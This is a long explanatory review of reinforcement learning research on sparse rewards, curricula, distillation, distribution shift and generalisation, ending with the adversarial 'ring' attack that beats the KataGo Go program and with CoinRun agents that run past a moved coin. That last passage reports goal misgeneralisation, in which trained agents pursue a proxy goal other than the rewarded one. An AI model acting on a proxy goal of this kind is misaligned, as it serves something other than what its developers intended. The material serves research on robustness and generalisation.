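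HCAPO replaces the second probability with the average hindsight probability over the whole rollout, so it doesn't have to estimate the second probability for each action. This shortcut can give the routine action more credit than the important one. In a rollout containing only those two actions, the average is 75 percent, so the routine action gets 1.2 and the important one 0.8. HCAPO reduces the effect of such errors by adding its credit to GRPO's score rather than replacing it, and by ignoring negative corrections in successful rollouts.

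Both papers report the same GRPO scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated shop. That allows a rough comparison of success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| PPO | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| SCALE | 97.4% | 83.8% |

SCALE's lead over the strongest competing methods was smaller, at most 4.1 points. Much of its advantage over PPO doesn't come from the credit formula. On a function-calling benchmark, a newer 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.3 percent with PPO, 46.3 percent with SCALE without the success credit, and 51.8 percent with the full SCALE method. Training a critic to predict success probably makes it a better critic in general.

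Neither HCAPO nor SCALE can produce a first success. HCAPO multiplies its ratio by the rollout's return, which is zero after a failure. A SCALE critic trained only on failures will learn to predict failure everywhere, so no action changes its prediction.

### Starting with easier tasks

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested four algorithms on a task that their starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, never solved. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to give the path from the centre to a named tip. The algorithms were a variant of GRPO, two methods that score individual steps, and one that encourages varied answers. The success rate stayed at zero with all four, though the model did learn with each of them on a version with three branches of three nodes, which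 it could already solve about 20 percent of the time.

One of the step-scoring methods, VinePPO, estimates a step's value by running extra rollouts from just before and just after it. Here the extra rollouts failed too, so every step had a value of zero. The other method lets a different model finish the rollouts. Prakash and Buvanesh used helper models that solved about 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs. The model being trained still didn't learn, even though at least half the steps received a nonzero score, and it often ended up repeating the same characters. They suspect that the helpers worked too differently from it.

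Making half the training set easy graphs with five branches of five nodes worked, without changing the GRPO variant. Other easy graphs didn't help. When the extra graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list instead of backtracking. Mixing all the types of graph also worked, so the developers didn't need to know in advance which type was useful.

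One of the helpers explains much of this success. It had trained only on the five-by-five graphs, yet it solved about 65 percent of the ten-by-ten ones. Practice on the easier task had made reward common on the hard task before the model had practised the hard task. This result comes from a small model on a single artificial puzzle, and both graph sizes require the same procedure.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, the source of the earlier result that gradually lengthening problems is as efficient as rewarding every step, generated their easier tasks automatically. They chained grade-school problems from GSM8K so that each answer became a number in the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the length of a letter. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on single problems, then on chains of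 two, and so on up to five, with a reward only for the last answer. These are its success rates beside those of alternatives that used the same amount of computation:

| Training | 2 problems | 5 problems | 6 problems | 7 problems | 8 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.1% | 3.6% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 37.1% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 43.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
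| All lengths mixed | 12.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 58.5% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

The model's success rate is still low on chains of six or more, which it never trained on, but it stayed ahead of the starting model even with 128 attempts per problem. The training also raised accuracy on harder mathematics, from 5.1 to 10.5 percent on the 2024 AIME competition and from 64.2 to 69.2 percent on MATH-500. Ordinary training on single GSM8K problems reached 6.9 percent on AIME and 66.2 percent on MATH-500.

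Getting better at single problems wasn't enough to solve chains of them. The starting model solved 82.8 percent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69 percent of chains of two, almost twice its actual rate. It apparently had trouble carrying a result from one problem into the next, which it couldn't learn from single problems.

Mixing all the lengths failed here, although mixing all the graphs had worked for Prakash and Buvanesh. The reason isn't clear. Training on the mix made the model much worse at chains of two, which it could often solve beforehand, so a shortage of rewards doesn't fully explain the failure.

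**Why a curriculum saves so much.** In Motwani and colleagues' simplified model, the agent gets step j right with probability q_j if everything before it is right. It completes h steps with probability

$$s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h$$

and the strength of the training signal from N rollouts is proportional to N·s_h, which for an untrained agent shrinks exponentially with h. The curriculum avoids this by adding step k + 1 only once q_k has reached 1 − ε, with ε set to about −ln(c)/H. The agent then gets through all the steps it has already learned with probability at least c, however many there are.

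In the earlier 40-part task, an agent that gets each part right 80 percent of the time succeeds once in about 7,500 rollouts. Under the curriculum, with c set to one half, the agent masters each step to about 98.3 percent before moving on. When it first meets step 40, it gets that far in half its rollouts and succeeds in about 40 percent of all rollouts. Each stage is now hardest at the end, when the agent fails the new step only about once in 1/ε rollouts. Since 1/ε is proportional to H, the batch has to grow only linearly with task length.

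The proof assumes that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps and sometimes gets each new step right when it first reaches that step. Lengthening the task gradually doesn't help the agent learn a step it can't do at all.

### Learning from a stronger model

A demonstration can supply that missing step. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each mathematics problem, then chose ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that it hadn't solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to only these twenty, and the student model trained on them briefly before returning to GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method also selected the practice problems by difficulty, so the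 demonstrations may not account for the whole gain.

A student trained by imitation sees only what the teacher does in situations the teacher reaches. In a long task, when the student makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it has no example of how to recover. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to watching a grandmaster play chess from positions that a novice rarely reaches. Learning from an outcome reward is more like playing without a coach and hearing only who won.

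*On-policy distillation* combines the student's own attempts with the teacher's judgment. The student produces the rollout, and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. As Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, write it, token yᵢ in state sᵢ gets the score

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

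If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 5 percent, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The score doesn't depend on passing a test, so even a group of sixteen failed rollouts produces a signal at every token. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the Qwen3 developers' version of the method with a fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning requires. Fu, Huang and colleagues list the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among those who have reported using the method or something close to it.

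Scoring more of a rollout does not make it proportionally more useful for training. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on 64 fixed rollouts for one mathematics problem and varied how much of each rollout the teacher scored. Scoring beyond the first 1,024 tokens added little. The later tokens were useful, but what the student learned from them largely overlapped with what it learned from the earlier ones. Training on any one block of 1,024 tokens closed between 46 and 70 percent of the gap between student and teacher on the other blocks.

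The method also depends on the right teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the best-performing teacher was the least effective one for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. A teacher was more likely to help if it gave higher probabilities to the tokens in the student's correct answers than to those in its incorrect ones.

In agent tasks, even a teacher that can do the work may guide the student poorly. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) had the teacher take over at the points where the student's choices differed most from the teacher's. The teacher could still finish the task from there, but when it only scored the student's tokens, its scores allowed the student to put off finishing. Looking at the same page again can be a plausible next action, so it can score well even when the agent should have finished by now.

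In a demonstration, an expert's reasoning may matter less than the expert's actions. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained a student model on a stronger model's actions with all the reasoning removed, and the student followed the teacher's general approach while still reasoning in its own way. If the same holds for human experts, logs of their commands and edits could serve as demonstrations even if nobody recorded the reasons behind them. But a person or another model must have done the task first, so distillation can't give the strongest available model a skill that no one else has.

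### When a task offers no foothold

Suppose an agent has to find out why a one-of-a-kind machine stops about once a year. Nobody can tell whether an investigation is halfway to the answer, so the agent can't be given partial credit. There are no demonstrations because nobody has solved the problem before, and practice on simpler machines may not help because they may fail for different reasons. Cai and colleagues write that "some external structure is needed" before rewards can teach a model anything about problems it always fails, but nobody can provide that structure in this case.

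Running more attempts works if the pass rate is one in a thousand and an attempt takes a minute, but not if an attempt takes a year. Exploration bonuses also need many attempts, and almost anything odd the agent does to the machine would count as new. A more promising option is to build what is missing, for instance by planting known faults in a simulation of the machine. The star graphs illustrate the risk that, if the planted faults are too simple, the agent will learn a shortcut that fails on the real machine.

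Otherwise, training on other tasks must already have given the agent a fair chance of success. Training on five-by-five graphs gave the model that chance on ten-by-ten ones, but the larger graphs differed only in size, whereas an unfamiliar machine can differ from everything in training in many ways at once.

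## What it means for a task to be far from the training distribution

An unfamiliar machine might have parts the agent has never seen, react differently to the same adjustment, or have a control panel the agent has never used. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such differences with a single variable, the *context*, which determines where an episode starts, what the agent can see, what each action does and what earns a reward. For a self-driving car, the context includes the city, the weather, the road surface and the destination. The context is fixed within an episode but can change between episodes. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the contexts in training and those the agent meets later.

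For an agent that has practised fixing bugs through a command line, the main kinds of shift look like this:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New situation | Where the episode starts | A repository the agent has never seen |
| Changed dynamics | What the actions do | A new library version in which a familiar call returns something else |
| Changed interface | What the agent sees, or which actions it has | A graphical editor instead of a command line |
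| Changed goal | What earns the reward | Making the export faster instead of stopping it from crashing |
| Longer task | How many dependent steps it takes | A fix that touches thirty files, after practice on single files |

Kirk and colleagues keep the set of available actions fixed, so their definition covers fog on a windscreen but not a different tool that the agent has to learn. The table counts both as changes of interface. An agent deployed at a new company may face several kinds of shift at once, such as unfamiliar code, in-house tools and longer assignments.

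### Unfamiliar, difficult and new

A task can be difficult without being unfamiliar. An agent may have attempted the same forty-part problem thousands of times in training and still fail it. A one-line fix in an obscure programming language, by contrast, is easy for anyone who knows the language but impossible for an agent that has never learned the syntax. The pass rate is low in both cases, so you can't tell the cause from the pass rate alone. The cause matters because a little practice may be enough for the obscure language, while the forty-part problem needs something like partial credit or a curriculum.

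An agent may fail because a position is unfamiliar or because it is too hard. One way to tell which is to start the agent in a position from which another agent can succeed. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) do this in *Can Agents Run Relay Race With Strangers?* by starting an agent partway through the runs of other, independently trained agents. If the agent fails from there, the position is more likely to be unfamiliar than too hard.

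Many tests mix unfamiliarity with difficulty. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The parked cars were 12 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11 to 12 units apart in the test, and a neural network's success rate fell from 86 to 18 percent. But a tighter space is also harder for an agent trained on it. To find out how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity, the researchers would have to train a second agent on the tighter spaces and compare its success rate there with the first agent's.

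A task can also have a new answer without being a new kind of task. Nobody may ever have multiplied two particular twelve-digit numbers, but the procedure is the same as for any others. Similarly, the proof of an open problem in mathematics is new to everyone, but the model that finds it may have practised writing proofs and having them checked many thousands of times. Such a proof is therefore weak evidence that the model could do a kind of work it has never practised, such as negotiating a lease.

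### Why distance is hard to measure

In a game that generates each level from a number, level 201 is no more similar to level 200 than to level 9,000,000. Some benchmarks vary a measurable quantity, such as the camera angle, but the size of the change may be a poor guide to its effect on the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that fails when the contrast of its screen changes, even though the game is the same.

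Researchers often measure the effect of a shift by the *generalisation gap*, the average return in training minus the average return in testing. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the test score, because an agent that acts at random in both settings has a gap of zero. In the parking task, policies written as small programs scored 26 percent in training and 16 percent in testing, a gap of 10 points. The neural network had a gap of 68 points but a slightly higher test score.

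The agent's own uncertainty is another possible stand-in for distance. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) run a policy 100 times on the same observation, each time randomly switching off about a fifth of the network's units. If the resulting action probabilities disagree strongly, the agent has probably had little practice with similar observations. They combine this disagreement with the ordinary spread of the action probabilities into an uncertainty score, and the agent asks a language model for advice when the score exceeds a set threshold. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, the method reached a reward of 0.95 on transfer tasks but brought no improvement on maps of the size the agent had trained on. The best threshold ranged from 0.12 to more than 0.9, partly depending on which language model gave the advice. Because the threshold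 varies so much, and because a network can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen, the score is useful for deciding when to ask for help but isn't a general measure of distance.

Outsiders usually can't list the tasks a frontier model was trained on, because the developers of the leading closed models publish neither their full pretraining text nor most of their reinforcement learning tasks. When such a model succeeds at a task, an outside researcher can't tell whether it transferred a skill or was trained on a near copy. Failure is also ambiguous, since the task may have been unfamiliar or just difficult.

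Full disclosure of the training text would solve only part of this, because a search for exact copies would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a task with the same steps under another name. Researchers can instead write new tasks after a model's training has ended, or invent a language for them, as Sun and colleagues did for their factory puzzles. This makes the solutions new to the model, but the kind of problem may still be familiar. The machines in those puzzles read symbols from the front of a queue and add others at the back, which is a standard model of computation, so the pretraining text very probably described similar machines.

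### How one mistake leads to another

Monteiro and colleagues point out that an agent can leave its training distribution even if it starts from a familiar state. Its mistakes change what it sees next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. For example, if an agent misreads an error message and rewrites the wrong file, the tests fail in a different way, and the agent faces a kind of broken repository that may never have come up in training.

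Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do when an agent has learned by copying an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the agent chooses a different action from the expert at step t, in states the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all steps.

One way to derive their bound is to imagine the agent and the expert working side by side, with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state, so the first disagreement comes at step t with probability at most εₜ. After that, the agent may be in states the expert never reached, where its training guarantees nothing. In the worst case, every step from t onward costs the agent 1 and would have cost the expert 0, which adds T − t + 1. Summing over all the steps at which the first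 disagreement could happen gives

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon$$

where C is the expected total cost, π is the agent's policy and π* is the expert's. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake can spoil.

For example, suppose a task takes 40 commands and the agent's error rate is 1 percent. If the errors are independent, the agent gets 0.4 commands wrong on average. If the first mistake makes every later command wrong too, the average is 7.2, and the bound allows up to 16. With 80 commands, the average for independent errors doubles to 0.8, while the average when the first mistake ruins the rest rises to about 25.

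No better bound holds in general. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction task in which a model relies on its own previous outputs. When the error rate ε is small, the number of mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. The paper's formula gives 6.4 mistakes in 40 steps at an error rate of 1 percent, slightly below the 7.2 expected if a second mistake could not cancel the first.

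Many mistakes do less harm because the agent can recover from them. Let u be the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the agent's extra cost is then at most uTε, provided ε is the error rate in the states the agent itself reaches. If three steps are enough to repair any wrong command, the extra cost of the 40-command task is at most 1.2. If the agent can delete the only copy of a file, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

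Copying an expert's runs doesn't keep ε low in the states the agent itself reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), addresses this by having the expert label those states. The agent first learns from the expert's runs. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the agent and repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve on all the states collected, so the method works well only if some policy can follow the expert in all of them.

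Reinforcement learning, like on-policy distillation, trains an agent on the states it reaches itself, so the agent practises recovering from the mistakes it commonly makes in training. On an unfamiliar task it is likely to make different mistakes, which it may never have practised recovering from.

### Which world is this?

Even an agent that behaves perfectly in every training environment has seen only some of the environments it could meet. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5 percent of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would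 work better.

A task in which part of the state is hidden from the agent is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training turns even a fully visible task into one. Many possible worlds fit everything that happened in training but differ elsewhere, and the agent can't see which of them it is in. In their *epistemic POMDP*, each episode begins with a random choice of world M, according to how probable M is given the training data D. A policy's score is its average return over these worlds:

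$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

If the probabilities are right, this is also the return to expect in testing.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and chooses one of ten labels. If it is wrong, it loses 1 point and guesses again with the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, the network either guessed right immediately or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. Two variants with the same training performance did better in testing. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

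Suppose the first guess is right for 90 percent of new pictures. Repeating a wrong guess loses 20 points on each remaining picture, or 2 points per picture on average across all new pictures. Trying the labels in order loses at most 9 points on each remaining picture, or at most 0.9 on average. Training gave the network no incentive to learn to try other labels, because it could memorise the label of every training picture and never needed a second guess.

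The best policy for the epistemic POMDP usually needs memory, because the results of earlier actions give clues about which world the agent is in. In the guessing game, the best policy without memory chooses labels at random, each with a chance proportional to the square root of its probability of being correct. If the picture is a shirt with probability 80 percent and a coat with probability 20 percent, the agent should guess "shirt" two thirds of the time. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, so adding the same amount everywhere is not a general remedy.

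**When a nearly certain policy is worse than chance.** Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible world and still do worse than random actions. At each step, the agent either stays, for a reward of 0, or switches. In 99 percent of the worlds that fit the training data, switching earns 1 point. In the remaining 1 percent it loses 199. Always switching is the best policy in 99 percent of the worlds, but its average return per step is

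$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1$$

A random agent switches half the time and averages −0.5. Making the penalty larger makes the policy that always switches arbitrarily bad.

The result depends on a rare but very large loss. If the penalty were only 1 point, always switching would be the best policy, averaging 0.98 points per step. Memory helps a great deal if the agent can see the penalty. An agent that stops switching if it loses 199 points averages about 7.9 points over ten steps, while one that always switches averages −10. A language-model agent can read the record of the episode, so it could behave like this. But if its first fix nearly always passed the tests in training, it has had little practice at changing its approach after a failure.

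### How many levels closed the gap

Experiments on video games between 2018 and 2020 measured how much variety an agent needs in training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right of the level. (Langosco and colleagues later used the game to study agents that stay skilled but pursue the wrong goal.) A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on any number of them and test on others. They did the same with random mazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it and needs memory. These are the success rates for the larger of their two main networks:

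| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, test | Mazes, training | Mazes, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

An agent trained on 100 levels scored almost perfectly on them but failed a third of new levels. The gap between training and test scores nearly closed at 4,000 levels in CoinRun, but the mazes needed tens of thousands. A smaller network trained on 4,000 CoinRun levels reached only 78.4 percent in testing.

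*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this to Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels raised even the training score. The researchers suggest that a larger set works as a curriculum.

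Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, starting every episode from the first level, much as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. Testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. A rising training score can therefore come from memorising a route.

All the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. The experiments therefore measure how many examples an agent needs to cover one distribution, not how well it performs outside that distribution. The agents started with random parameters, so the counts don't apply to a language model already trained on a lot of code.

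The training method can help an agent generalize from a limited set of levels. With only 50 levels of Procgen's maze game, Ghosh and colleagues found that ordinary PPO did worse on new mazes as training went on and ended up worse than the untrained policy. They avoided this decline by training four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalizing disagreement between them, and combining them. With 200 levels, the combined policy beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth.

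### Longer goals

If an agent can reach every nearby goal, it may be able to reach distant ones without further training. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works for an agent that is *invariant to planning*, meaning that it takes the same action toward a distant goal as it would toward a waypoint on the best route there. Suppose it handles every trip of up to 10 metres. Any goal within 20 metres has a waypoint within 10, so the agent sets off correctly, and the same reasoning then extends to 40 metres, 80 and so on. One way to build such an agent is to have it learn estimates of the distance d between states that always satisfy

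$$d(s, g) \le d(s, w) + d(w, g)$$

for a state s, waypoint w and goal g. The agent then picks the action that leaves the shortest estimated distance to the goal.

Real agents lose some reliability with each doubling of distance. On a simple navigation task, several standard designs kept about half their success rate when the distance doubled, while a design built around this inequality kept about 80 percent. At those rates, three doublings would leave the standard designs with 12.5 percent of their original success rate and the other design with 51 percent. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Success rates differed clearly between methods, but all of them fell.

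The proof assumes that the agent has mastered short trips from every possible starting point, so reaching a distant goal means taking a longer route through familiar states. A longer software project usually also brings unfamiliar situations, so success on longer versions of a puzzle or a walk is only limited evidence of how an agent would do on longer software projects.

### Programs and neural networks

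Several earlier studies reported that policies written as short programs performed better on unfamiliar tests than neural networks. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined this claim and found that much of the difference came from how researchers had trained the networks.

A neural network lapped a simulated racetrack in 54 seconds, faster than a program's 61, but it crashed on two new tracks that the program finished. Rajabpour and colleagues then halved the weight that the reward gave to speed along the track. With this change, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the training track, and they took 77 seconds, but 76 percent of them finished one new track and 69 percent the other. Like the robot that looks through windows, the slower networks gave up some reward in training for a method that works in more places.

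The other change was to give the network less information. In a set of grid puzzles, a network given the whole grid solved the small staircase and maze tasks every time but failed completely on 100-by-100 grids. A network given only the neighbouring cells and its own last action solved four of the five puzzles perfectly at both sizes. It could learn rules such as "follow the right-hand wall", which work in a maze of any size. On the fifth puzzle, its score fell from 0.59 on the small grids to 0.04 on the large ones.

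*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026) explains these results with two conditions. The type of policy must be able to represent a solution that works outside the training distribution, and training must be able to find that solution. In the cases it examines, both programs and networks could represent such a solution, but the networks' training had to be changed before it found one.

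Programs may still have an advantage on tasks that need a particular data structure. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with few walls, where the agent must remember which places it has visited. A language model that wrote and improved Python programs arrived at breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that works on a map of any size. A neural network with memory scored 0.09 out of 1 on the 20-by-20 training maps and 0.11 on 100-by-100 maps. The comparison is uneven, because the program could jump between distant cells while searching. The network also failed on the training maps, so its low score on the larger ones reflects a failure to learn the task.

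## Skilled agents that fail in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also fail in an unfamiliar situation without losing its skill. In one well-studied case, a Go program far stronger than any human lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. In another, agents ran and jumped safely through dangerous game levels but went to the wrong place.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. At 4,096 *visits* per move, where a visit is roughly one position examined, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

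Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass, but while choosing a move it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply.

The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it faced a sparse reward. The researchers used a curriculum in which the adversary first played early versions saved during KataGo's training, then faced stronger versions and more search as its win rate rose. It also learned from lost games, because its network had to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board.

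The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. Training the new adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

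The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82 percent of 50 games at one million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start when playing KataGo in 2026. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Other players have used the ring attack against four other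 strong Go programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

### Why self-play missed the ring

Even novices can quickly learn to defend against this attack. The positions it relies on are legal but almost never come up in ordinary play. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated in a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. Even if misjudging a ring always lost the game, fixing the error would raise KataGo's win rate in ordinary play by less than 0.1 percentage points. The incentive to fix it is even smaller in self-play, because the opponent misjudges the ring too. But an adversary that steers toward rings can use the same error to win nearly every game.

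Wu also suggested that the error comes from how KataGo's network counts a group's liberties. The network was *convolutional*, which means each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. It could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, so the network overestimates the group's safety. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the other important features, the misjudgment went away.

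Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. It reached a professional level but still lost 78 percent of games to an adversary that used rings. The new program also learned only from games against itself, so self-play is the more likely cause.

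### Defences since the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended program, the adversary won again with a slightly different ring. The results below come from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work. In every row after the first two, the adversary trained against a defended or redesigned program.

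| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
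| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo still had the weakness after an extra year and a half of training on ring positions. The rise from 27 to 56 percent doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the adversaries differed in design and training time.

The most systematic defence took nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat every earlier adversary but not the ninth. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5 percent of the final version's computation, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. The defence had therefore made attacks trained with little computation much less effective when KataGo searched deeply. Training against many more attacks might work better, but in this experiment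 finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevents KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

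Rarity is therefore only part of the explanation. A ring can be large or small, enclose a living group or a dead one, and race against other groups for liberties. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu wrote that what KataGo learns from ordinary capturing races doesn't carry over well enough to this huge variety of rings. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge correctly, but that nobody knows how to make a network fully reliable on them. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that transformers alone will remove the weakness.

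Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a related problem in self-play agents across seven small environments, including simple forms of poker. An adversary could remove some of the agents' legal moves, and the agents did not recover with longer training. This is weaker evidence about ordinary play, where opponents can't take moves away.

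### Running past the coin

KataGo was still playing to win when it misjudged the ring, but the agents that Langosco and colleagues tested behaved as though they had a goal other than the one they were rewarded for. The researchers used CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but for testing the researchers put it in a random reachable place.

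The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 different levels got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have done slightly better because it got stuck or killed less often, so it was probably collecting most coins just because they lay in its path.

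Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the error, and doing it more often reduced the error further. The agents had little incentive to change. If an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up in about half the altered levels, it loses only about 1 percent of the total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

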